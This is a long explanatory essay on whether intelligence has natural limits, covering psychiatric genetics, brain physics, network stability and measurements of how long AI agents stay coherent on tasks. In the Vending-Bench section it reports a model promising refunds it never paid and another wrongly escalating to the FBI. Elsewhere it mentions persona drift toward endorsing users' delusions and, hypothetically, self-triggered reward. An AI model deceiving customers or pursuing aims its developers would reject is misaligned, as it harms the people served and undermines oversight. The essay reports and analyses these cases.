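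The pattern for schizophrenia is the reverse of what an intelligence cliff would produce. In 2015 Kenneth Kendler and colleagues reported on about 1.2 million Swedish men who took an IQ test at around the age of 18. Across the whole range of scores, the risk of schizophrenia rose by 3.8% for every point lower a man scored, so a man who scored 15 points lower than another had 1.75 times the risk. Early effects of the illness may have lowered some of the scores, so the study doesn't show that intelligence protects people, but it does make it hard to argue that too much intelligence causes schizophrenia.

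Bipolar disorder gives the idea more support. James MacCabe and colleagues (2010) followed more than 700,000 Swedish pupils and found that those with excellent grades at 16 were nearly four times as likely as average pupils to develop the disorder. Pupils with the worst grades had nearly double the average risk. But grades reflect energy and ambition as well as intelligence. Catharine Gale and colleagues (2013) studied the intelligence test scores of a million Swedish men, and in the full group the risk of a hospital stay for bipolar disorder fell as scores rose. The risk rose again at the top scores only among men with no other psychiatric diagnosis. There may be a real effect, but it depends on the measure and on who is in the sample.

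Nesse could reply that the trait in his model isn't intelligence. He has said that it is unlikely to be anything so obvious, and suggests candidates such as the rate at which adolescent brains prune their connections. This would reconcile the model with the Swedish data, but it would also make the model less relevant to AI, because a cliff in neural pruning is specific to brains.

All these studies stop at the top of the human range. They give no sign of a limit there, but a take-off would go much further, and we can't learn from surveys of people what happens at ten times the ability of the smartest person alive.

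### Reading the genes

Lawn and colleagues tested part of the cliff-edge model directly. If the model is right, people who carry many schizophrenia variants but don't have the disorder should have slightly more children. Comparing carriers with non-carriers is more reliable than comparing families, because people receive their variants at conception, so upbringing and illness can't affect which ones they carry. They estimated 0.003 extra children for each doubling of the odds of schizophrenia, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.009. They concluded that the variants bring no advantage in fertility, though they found a small increase in the number of sexual partners.

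The result is consistent with the model, but also with no benefit at all. People in the study had 1.8 children on average, so a 1.35% benefit is 0.024 children per standard deviation of the trait. Doubling a 1% risk corresponds to a shift of about 0.27 standard deviations. The model therefore predicts roughly 0.007 extra children per doubling, which is inside the interval. Another UK Biobank analysis, of about 32,000 people, found slightly more children among those with higher genetic risk, but the researchers thought the effect was too small to explain why schizophrenia persists.

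Selection also works slowly, which makes it hard to infer a cliff from the mere survival of schizophrenia. Mitteroecker and Merola calculate that selection would need about 180 generations to halve the rate of the disorder even if the variants had no benefit. New mutations also keep arising, and selection barely acts on variants with tiny individual effects. Nesse himself has set aside the cliff explanation for schizophrenia because he can't identify which trait would have the cliff. He now prefers the explanation that a rapid shift to life in complex social groups left human brains vulnerable in many ways at once.

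*A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type* (Starr and Fraser, 2025) gives more direct evidence of a trade-off for autism. Using measurements of gene activity in more than a million neurons from six species, Starr and Fraser found that the more common a type of neuron is, the more slowly its gene activity generally changes over evolution, presumably because a harmful change in a common type does more damage. Between humans and marmosets, the correlation between how common a type is and how much its gene activity has changed was between −0.73 and −0.84 in three regions of the cortex.

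This pattern is much weaker on the human line. Starr and Fraser used gorillas to work out which changes happened on the human side after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The correlation was −0.77 on the chimpanzee side but only −0.19 on the human side. The main exception was the most common type of neuron in the cortex, which connects cortical areas and which earlier research had linked to autism. It had changed much faster than its abundance would suggest. In these cells, genes with strong links to autism were about four times as likely as expected to be less active in humans than in chimpanzees.

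Diet, age or laboratory conditions could have caused this difference. To rule them out, Starr and Fraser used clusters of brain tissue grown from fused human and chimpanzee cells, in which both sets of genes share the same surroundings. Without selection, the human version of each gene should be as likely to be more active than the chimpanzee version as less active. Of the 32 autism-linked genes whose activity had changed in the human lineage, 27 were less active in the human version. Among those that had changed in the chimpanzee lineage, the split was about even.

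The gene *DLG4* shows how this could make autism more common. Its activity in these neurons is 2.5 times as high in chimpanzees as in humans, and losing one of its two copies causes autism in people. If the normal human level is 1, a chimpanzee that lost a copy would fall from 2.5 to about 1.25, still above the normal human level, while a person who lost one would fall to 0.5.

Starr and Fraser make a good case that selection lowered the activity of these genes, but not that it did so because lower activity made people more intelligent. Activity also fell in other genes that control synapses or switch further genes on and off, so the autism genes may have changed as part of a broader shift. Nobody can measure how common autism is among chimpanzees well enough to check the last step of the argument. *Keeping the balance*, a review of such trade-offs, describes a similar case in the gene *AUTS2*.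 Part of this gene came under strong selection after our ancestors split from the Neanderthals, and the gene is also linked to autism and intellectual disability.

Autism is also a poor example of a mind breaking down. Many autistic people reason very well, and the common genetic variants that raise the chance of autism tend to go with slightly more education, whereas those for schizophrenia tend to go with lower test scores. Having fewer children reduces a person's reproductive fitness, but it isn't evidence of how well they think.

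The genetic work fits a trade-off specific to human biology better than a law for all minds. Still, it may be true more generally that strong selection for one result tends to use up spare capacity elsewhere. Engineers are also tempted to sacrifice spare capacity in this way. But genes vary from person to person, so a species whose average is near the point of failure always loses some members, whereas a developer can test one AI system and copy it exactly. The copies can then run much closer to that point without any of them failing, although an undetected fault would affect every copy at once.

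### The limits of brain tissue

In *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 *Scientific American* article, Douglas Fox asks whether physics prevents brains from becoming much more powerful. The obvious way to improve brains is to make them bigger, but ours already use 20% of our energy at rest while making up 2% of our weight. Communication takes about 80% of the energy used in the cortex.

Longer connections make this worse. Nerve signals travel faster along thicker fibres, called axons, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises the speed by only about 40%. If a brain doubled in every dimension, signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time, which would require axons four times as thick. Since the axons would also be twice as long, each would use eight times the energy and take up 32 times the volume, in a skull with only eight times the room. Large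 brains avoid this by keeping most connections local and accepting slower links between distant areas.

Shrinking the brain's parts makes its signals noisier. Neurons produce signals with ion channels, tiny valves that heat can open at random. Stiffer valves would misfire less but need more energy to work, so neurons instead use many loose ones, and a single misfire makes no difference. The Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that this protection fails in axons about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, where one valve can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

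Evolution has found some ways round these problems. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, but primate neurons hardly vary in size. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit, but he expects diminishing returns from adding more brain tissue.

These calculations are the most solid evidence about why human intelligence stopped where it did, but they are about parts that machines don't use. Optical fibre carries signals millions of times faster than axons do, and a longer cable doesn't have to be thicker. Noise does affect chips. Fox warned that transistors would behave unpredictably at around 10 nanometres, when one stray atom of boron could matter. Chip makers have since largely avoided that particular problem by reshaping the transistor so that its channel needs hardly any added atoms. Evolution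 can't redesign its parts this way, because every intermediate version has to be a working animal.

### When large networks become unstable

A better candidate for a law covering all minds comes from mathematics. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked whether a large, complex system is likely to be stable. He considered $n$ quantities, such as the populations of different species, each of which returns to its normal level if left alone. Let $x_i$ be how far quantity $i$ is from normal, and $a_{ij}$ the strength with which quantity $j$ affects it. Then

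$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j.$$

May chose the interactions at random. Each pair has a probability $C$ of being connected, and the strengths average zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. For large $n$, the system is almost certain to be stable if

$$\sigma\sqrt{nC} < 1,$$

and almost certain to be unstable if the left side exceeds 1. Take $\sigma = 0.2$ and connect a tenth of the pairs. With 100 parts the left side is 0.63, so a disturbance dies away. It reaches 1 at 250 parts and 2 at 1,000. The system becomes unstable simply by growing, with no change in the parts or in how strongly they interact. If minds were like this, size alone could eventually make them unstable.

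Two parts are enough to show what the formula leaves out:

| Effect of B on A | Effect of A on B | What happens to a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | It fades |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | It grows without limit |
| 1.2 | −1.2 | It swings back and forth, then fades |
| 1.2 | 0 | It fades |

The growth rates are $-1 \pm \sqrt{ab}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two effects. In the second row one growth rate is $+0.2$, so the disturbance grows. In the last two rows at least one effect is just as strong, but the system is stable because the parts oppose each other or because influence runs in only one direction. A one-way chain of any length and strength is stable in this sense, although a disturbance may grow for a while before it fades.

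Designed and trained systems have such an arrangement, unlike random wiring. In May's own example, a random system of 12 species with 15% of the possible connections is almost never stable, but one with the same number of connections grouped into three separate blocks of four is stable 35% of the time. Engineers can also weaken each connection as they add more. At 1,000 parts in the example above, halving $\sigma$ to 0.1 brings the system back to the threshold. Neural network developers routinely do this by choosing random starting weights whose typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so that signals neither explode nor vanish as the network gets wider.

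In 1988 the physicists Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers found a similar threshold in random neural networks. Their artificial neurons follow

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\tanh(x_j),$$

where the connections $J_{ij}$ are random with a standard deviation of $g/\sqrt{N}$ and $N$ is the number of neurons. The function $\tanh$ stops any neuron's output from exceeding 1. In a large network, activity dies out if $g$ is below 1. Above 1 it becomes chaotic, which means that two almost identical starting states soon lead to completely different activity. With a fixed standard deviation of 0.05, a network of 100 neurons has $g = 0.5$ and goes quiet, while one of 1,000 has $g = 1.6$ and becomes chaotic. The crossover comes at 400.

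A system past the threshold can still work. For example, a single neuron that excites itself with strength 2 has an unstable resting state at zero, so any nudge sends it to either $+1.92$ or $-1.92$, where it stays. It can therefore store one bit, which it could not do below the threshold. Chaos before training can also be useful. In 2009 David Sussillo and Larry Abbott trained initially chaotic networks to produce chosen patterns, including the movements of walking and running. Training suppressed the chaos, but it worked best when the network started out chaotic.

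So neither result sets a maximum size for a mind. They show that a system can suddenly become unstable if it grows without any change to its connections. This is a bigger worry for thousands of AI agents that act on one another's messages than for a single neural network, because developers check a network at each size, while nobody designs the whole system of agents. Language models also feed their own output back in as they write, so even a network with no internal loops may become unstable over a long run. Researchers would have to measure whether mistakes in that outer loop fade or build up.

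### Does every gain have to cost something?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued for a different kind of limit, that making a mind better at one thing makes it worse at others. He concluded that a mind superior at everything is as impossible as an animal that outcompetes every other species in that species' own habitat. Kelly similarly argues that engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He also denies that minds can be ranked on a single scale, since squirrels remember the locations of thousands of acorns for years, which no human could do.

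Hoel drew on the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. According to these theorems, all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose each of three days is either wet or dry, and a forecaster sees the first two and predicts the third. There are eight possible sequences, and any prediction rule is right in exactly four of them.

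But the weather doesn't produce all sequences equally often. If each day has an 80% chance of matching the one before, the rule "same as yesterday" is right 80% of the time and its opposite 20%. The theorem averages over worlds that are mostly random noise, and a mind doesn't need to do well in those. Taken literally, the theorem would also mean that humans are no better than worms at solving problems.

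*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Hoel and Kelly, grants that no mind can be best at everything but finds no reason to think the limit is near human ability. One of its arguments is that people who do well on tests of one mental ability, such as memory, also tend to do well on tests of others, such as reasoning, which would be odd if being better at one meant being worse at the others. Savants, who have one exceptional skill and often severe difficulties elsewhere, are rare, and some have no obvious difficulties.

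This argument is weaker than it looks, because abilities could go together even if every brain faces trade-offs. Some people may have healthier brains overall. Similarly, people with large houses also tend to have expensive cars because some households have more money, even though every household has to choose how to divide it. This makes little difference for AI, though, because developers can increase the total resources by adding memory and computing power.

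The reply's point about software is stronger. If a sharp memory interferes with creativity, a person is stuck with whatever balance their brain has, but a program could switch modes to suit the task. Current systems already do this in simple ways, as with GPT-6 Astra's effort settings. Switching still takes time and memory, and the system has to recognise which mode a task needs. Hoel, who first published his essay in 2017, has since accepted that single systems can do well at many tasks, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

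The same essay argues that evolution selected human intelligence to meet needs that an AI designed for research wouldn't have. Our ancestors lived in groups, where being likeable could be more useful than being right, and each person had to learn most of what their neighbours already knew. Such an AI could give up the abilities that serve those needs. This is another example of the mismatch of values, and it is plausible, although nobody has measured how much ability we lose because of our social lives.

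A reader's comment below the reply makes the most useful point about timing: if intelligence consists of many specialised parts, as Kelly believes, there may be no single improvement that raises all of them together. Developers would then have to improve the parts separately, and the weakest would hold back the rest. AI could still pass human ability, but its rise would be more gradual. Kelly's case therefore supports a slower take-off much better than it supports a human maximum. Even if intelligence has a limit, humans may be far below it, just as a cheetah runs at only about a ten-millionth of the speed of light.

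### Could an AI be mentally ill?

Some writers argue, without relying on evidence from human disorders, that any sufficiently general mind could have a mental disorder. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a conference abstract that BJPsych Open published without its usual peer review, Clarke (2025) argues that a future general AI can suffer from mental illness because people can and such an AI will be a person. Clarke defines a person as a conscious being that can create new knowledge. To support the claim that a general AI will be a person, Clarke points out that a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain, and argues that a successful simulation of a conscious brain would itself be conscious.

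The deduction only works if the first step means that *every possible* person can become mentally ill. We know that humans can, but whether other kinds of mind can is what's in dispute. The simulation argument establishes only that an exact simulation of a brain with schizophrenia would presumably have schizophrenia. This would matter for a take-off that began with copies of human brains, but not for one that began with language models, which nobody builds by copying neurons.

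Even if an argument of this kind were sound, a forecaster would still need to know how often failures happen, whether they become more common as systems improve, and how long repairs take. Almost any complex machine can fail, and the effect on a take-off depends on these details. Developers can restart an AI from a saved copy in minutes, which psychiatrists cannot do for a patient.

*Limits of and to (artificial) Intelligence*, a forum post, goes further than Clarke, claiming that a general AI would be prone to nearly every human disorder apart from social anxiety and those with biological causes. The post offers no tests but suggests some mechanisms that don't require a brain. A system might find ways to trigger its own reward without doing the work, much as an addict does. It might explain everything with a theory that nothing could disprove, as in a delusion. Or it might hold contradictory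 beliefs without noticing, because no teacher is left to correct it. Developers can look for each of these directly by checking an AI's work at intervals and recording whether errors become more frequent the longer it runs.

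## Measuring how long AI systems stay coherent

A long run can go wrong even if the model never changes. Errors can accumulate, as when a wrong assumption in the first hour spoils everything that depends on it. The system's aims or character can drift, so that it works competently towards the wrong goal. It can also get stuck in a loop, repeating an action or a thought.

Researchers measure how errors build up by giving AIs tasks of different lengths and recording how often the AIs succeed. They detect drift by comparing a system's behaviour or internal activity late in a run with that at the start. They find loops by reading transcripts.

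### What a time horizon counts

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), written for METR, introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of accumulated error. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI would succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks, runs the AI six times on each task, and fits a curve to the results.

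A time horizon is measured in the hours a task would take a person. An AI with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily run for 16 hours, and METR says that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A horizon therefore measures subjective time and doesn't directly measure calendar time.

It also doesn't measure the total amount of work. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The human times come from contractors new to the work, so an experienced employee might finish the same task much faster.

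### The half-life model

Why should an AI that can do a day's work fail at two days' work? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of human task time. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}.$$

An AI with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's explanation is that long tasks consist of many steps, failing any step ruins the whole task, and AIs are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

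The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, since setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives $t = 0.32\,T$. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP podcast, 2026) rounds to 4 hours 50. The figures for GPT-5 are METR's, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
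| Half-life model | $T$ | $0.32\,T$ | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

All the ratios fall short of the prediction. METR has revised its task suite and estimates since the earlier entries, so small differences between rows mean little, but the ratio for Opus 4.5 falls short by more than a factor of three.

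Ord has since changed his mind. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that adds a second number, $k$, to the curve:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}.$$

When $k$ is 1, this is the half-life model. When $k$ is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on, and when $k$ is above 1 it rises. The estimated $k$ was below 1 for every AI, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The predicted ratio between the horizons becomes $0.32^{1/k}$, or 0.15 for a typical AI and 0.05 for a human. Opus 4.5's ratio would fit a $k$ of about 0.48. Ord had expected from its two horizons that its $k$ would be closer to the human value, but the fitted value was similar to other AIs'. This puzzled him, and he suspected there was too little data on any one model.

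The choice of curve matters most when work must be reliable. Under the half-life model, an AI with a 16-hour horizon could do 14-minute tasks with 99% reliability. With $k$ at 0.6, it could do only 50-second tasks that reliably. Ord says that METR's own curve, which fits slightly better, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the two-number curve does. Nobody knows how long a task today's AIs can complete 99% of the time.

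### Does the risk fall, or do the tasks differ?

The same curve can appear whether or not the risk falls during each run. If it does fall, an AI that gets through the first hours becomes more dependable, which is good for long runs. But the risk could instead be constant within each task and differ between tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of 16 hours. The overall 50% horizon is then three hours and the 80% horizon is 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The average risk falls over time because most of the attempts that last a long time are at the easier kind of task.

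METR's results show that tasks of equal length do vary this much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore depends largely on which tasks it can do, and only partly on luck during the run.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve with $k$ below 1 is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, so measuring the curve better can't show which is happening. Zhao proposes using the repeated runs instead. If the risk is constant, completing a three-hour task twice is as hard as completing one six-hour task of the same kind, because both involve six hours of risk. If an AI succeeds at both three-hour runs more often than it succeeds at the six-hour task, then doubling the length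 has more than doubled the risk.

Zhao applied this to METR's public data and found no model whose risk clearly fell. The risk appeared to rise for all five leading models in the older release, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had launched at different times. The results from the newer release are less clear. The risk appeared to rise for three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison, but for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people.

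A rising risk could mean that mistakes compound, or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs, with no deterioration during the run. Zhao concludes that researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart. The method also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, which METR's data can't confirm. Even so, the method gives good reason not to infer from the horizons that AIs grow steadier as they work.

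Human completion time may also be an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AIs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AIs. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in the measured success rate could move it a long way. This sensitivity, together with a mixture of easy and hard tasks, could explain the model's low ratio even if nothing is unusual about how it holds up over time.

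### Newer models and real work

METR warns that its 2026 task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimates below that are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite contains few very long tasks and that people often guessed how long these take humans instead of measuring it.

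In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title states its result. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double every 3.6 months. This account is third-hand and doesn't establish how long a task the model can finish reliably. If 40 hours is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 13 hours under the half-life model, six hours with $k$ at 0.6, and under four hours at Opus 4.5's ratio between the two horizons.

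The update also included work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. An AI might therefore stay coherent for a week of programming that can be scored automatically and still produce a poor research plan in an afternoon.

Results from inside AI companies are lower than the benchmark would suggest. OpenAI found that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. The half-life model predicts a steeper fall, from 46% to about 21%, when length doubles. A curve through both points has a $k$ of about 0.44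 and an 80% horizon of roughly 10 minutes. The writer Ramez Naam calculates a similar horizon for OpenAI, 16 minutes, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His figure for Google is nine minutes.

Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark give 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from METR's use of contractors unfamiliar with the work, which Naam says could account for a factor of up to ten. Success depends more on the kind of task than on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models, a much larger difference than doubling a task's length makes. Staff also choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that they may have changed the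 mix as the models improved. The companies' figures are a better guide than the benchmark to how long an AI researcher can work unsupervised today, but a worse guide to how fast that time is growing.

### Running a shop for a simulated year

Success rates don't show how runs fail, so Kwa and colleagues read the transcripts of failed runs by GPT-4 and the later o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but 2 of o1's 32. Giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's. The newer model was better at ceasing to repeat failed actions, though it often did so by abandoning the task.

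*Vending-Bench*, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, tests endurance more directly. An AI runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. It orders stock, sets prices and collects the money. Each decision is easy, so the hard part is making thousands of them without losing track.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than the one person who tried the task, but some of its runs collapsed. In one, a minor error about when a delivery would arrive led it to decide that the business had closed, and then to try to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Backlund and Petersson found little connection between when runs broke down and when the model's memory filled up, so forgetting alone does not explain the breakdowns.

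Later models stay coherent for longer. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year, and in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 on average. It also promised customers refunds that it didn't pay. The model pursued profit consistently throughout, but by means its developer would not want. A forecast needs to consider the stability of a model's aims as well as its coherence, because a model that stays coherent for longer can also pursue a bad aim for longer.

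Language models can fall into loops because their own output becomes part of their input. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) showed that each time a model repeats a phrase, another repetition becomes more likely. In 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted transcripts in which it called itself a disgrace dozens of times in a row while failing at a programming task. A Google manager described this as an infinite looping bug.

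AI systems can get stuck in pleasant loops as well as unhappy ones. When Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely to each other, almost all the conversations moved towards consciousness, gratitude and spiritual themes, and many ended in near-silence or strings of symbols. Each copy's replies encouraged the other to continue the same way. Regular outside checks, such as running a program to see whether it crashes, should help break such loops.

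### Drifting out of character

*The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 paper by Christina Lu and colleagues, measures drift using a model's internal activity. Developers train a language model to play a helpful assistant, but it can also play many other characters. Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three openly available models while the models played hundreds of roles, and found a direction in that activity that separates the assistant from more exotic roles. They could see when a model was leaving its usual character by tracking its position along this direction.

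The models stayed close to the assistant persona during programming and writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in discussions of what AIs are. When they were far from it, they were more likely to claim to be someone else or to go along with a user's delusions. In tests with prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, limiting how far the models' activity could move cut those replies by about half, with little loss of ability.

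The result is fairly reassuring for AI research, since most of the work would be technical. The latest message also predicted a model's position well, which suggests that drift depends more on what a conversation is about than on how long it lasts. But these conversations were far shorter than a research project, so they can't show whether a slow drift, too small to notice in an hour, would matter after a subjective year.

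### Do psychiatric labels explain anything?

Some researchers describe such failures in clinical terms. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, sorts them into 32 disorders, including one for useless repetition that they name after obsessive-compulsive disorder. They present this as an analogy and do not claim that AIs suffer from human illnesses.

A medical diagnosis is useful when it predicts something beyond the symptoms that led to it, such as other symptoms or which treatment will work. The psychiatric name for repetition predicts neither, whereas Holtzman and colleagues' account predicts that each repetition will make the next more likely and that changing how the model picks its next word will help. In the vending-machine case, the false belief about a delivery explains the message to the FBI, which "paranoia" would only describe.

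Human categories may also fit AIs poorly. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AIs combine abilities and failings in patterns unlike ours, showing superhuman insight but also making errors that few people would make. If so, finding one symptom in an AI gives little reason to expect the others that accompany it in people. A list like Watson and Hessami's can still help testers remember what to look for, but it provides no evidence that more capable minds break down more often.

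### Are larger models steadier?

In his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, meaning that less of what they do serves a consistent set of goals. He asked one small group of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another to rank them by coherence. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

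This measures opinions, and a simple creature such as a sea slug may seem coherent only because it does so little that it has few chances to act inconsistently.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with a measurement. They ran models repeatedly on the same task and divided the error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. For a numerical answer with squared error, the division is

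$$\text{average error} = (\text{average answer} - \text{correct answer})^2 + \text{variance of the answers}.$$

Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a mean squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same error, but all of it comes from variance. A model that alternates between 80 and 100 has an average answer of 90 and an error of 200, half from bias and half from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance error-incoherence, which is 0, 1 and 0.5 in these examples.

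In every task and leading model tested, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. Harder problems take longer, which could explain part of this, but the pattern also appeared when a model happened to reason for longer than usual about the same question. Deliberately giving a model a larger reasoning budget made it slightly more coherent. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more often a sign that a run has become incoherent than the cause.

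The effect of model size varied between experiments. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often only as coherent as smaller models, or less so. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

That is weaker than Sohl-Dickstein's original idea, and it is easy to misread, because incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, not the amount. If a larger model cuts bias from 90 to 5 and variance from 10 to 5, its incoherence rises from 10% to 50% while its total error falls tenfold. Most people would call that model steadier. The results are not evidence that models become unable to act coherently beyond some size, but they do suggest that the remaining failures of very capable models will be harder to predict from one run to the next.

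Developers can reduce variance more easily than bias. If errors are random, taking the most common answer from several runs will remove many of them, but if every run has the same bias, even a hundred runs will produce the same wrong answer. This method works for questions whose answers can be compared. It is much less useful for a month-long project, where two runs may make different but equally reasonable choices on the first day and end with results that can't be compared.

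### A fast mind reaches its limits sooner

Because horizons count subjective time, the calendar time an AI takes to reach one is the horizon divided by the speed ratio.

| Speed ratio | 16 hours of work | 40 hours of work | A subjective year | A subjective century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 hours | 4 hours | 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 300 | 3.2 minutes | 8 minutes | 29 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 58 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 8.8 hours | 5 weeks |

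If mistakes depend on the number of steps, a faster mind does the same amount of sound work before it fails, but finishes it sooner. The main difficulty is supervision. A manager who checks once a day has ten subjective days of work to review if the mind runs at ten times human speed, and 2.7 subjective years if it runs at 1,000 times. No published test comes close to showing that an AI can work alone on one project for that long.

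The economist Robin Hanson considered a similar problem in *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines an economy of "ems", software copies of human brains that typically run about 1,000 times faster than people. Hanson expects ems to grow rigid with experience. Older people rely more on what they already know and adapt less easily, and he notes that large programs also become harder to change as programmers adapt them to successive demands. He supposes that an em might stay useful for something like a subjective century, which at that speed would take about five weeks of calendar time. Its employer would then replace it with a copy saved when it was younger.

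Today's language models don't age in this way, since their weights stay fixed while they run and only the text they are working from grows. A new run starts with the same abilities as the last one, so an employer can undo any drift by clearing the text. Hanson's worry would apply more directly to an AI that kept learning on the job, which many developers want.

### Restarting from a saved copy

Restarting is the obvious remedy for short endurance. Suppose a project needs 2,000 hours of human work, and an AI that works 1,000 times faster has a half-life of 16 hours of task time. Its chance of finishing in a single run is $2^{-125}$, effectively zero. Now suppose someone checks the work after every 16 hours of task time and, if it has gone wrong, restarts the AI from the last good copy. Half the attempts fail, so each of the 125 stretches takes two attempts on average. The AI therefore does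 4,000 hours of work instead of 2,000, and finishes in four calendar hours instead of two.

The checks take more time. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each of the 250 attempts, checking takes 62.5 hours, and the whole project finishes about 30 times faster than a human would finish it, not 1,000 times. If the AI can do the checks at its own speed, the project finishes about 490 times faster. How much mild instability slows the project therefore depends mainly on how long it takes to recognise a failure.

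Imperfect checks are a bigger threat. If they miss 1% of the failed stretches, the chance that all 125 accepted stretches are sound is 29%. Later work may expose some of the faults, but a drift in aims could be harder to catch than a programming error, because the system's work may still pass every test of competence.

The value of $k$, which is disputed, also affects how well restarting works. Suppose an AI completes a 16-hour task half the time, and the task is instead divided among four fresh copies that work for four hours each, with perfect handovers and no checks. If the risk of failure is constant, the chance of success stays at 50%. If the risk really falls during a task, with $k$ at 0.6, the chance of success drops to 30%, because every fresh copy has to go through the risky early period again. If the risk rises, with $k$ at 1.5, the chance of success improves to 71%. Zhao's results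 slightly favour the case where restarting helps.

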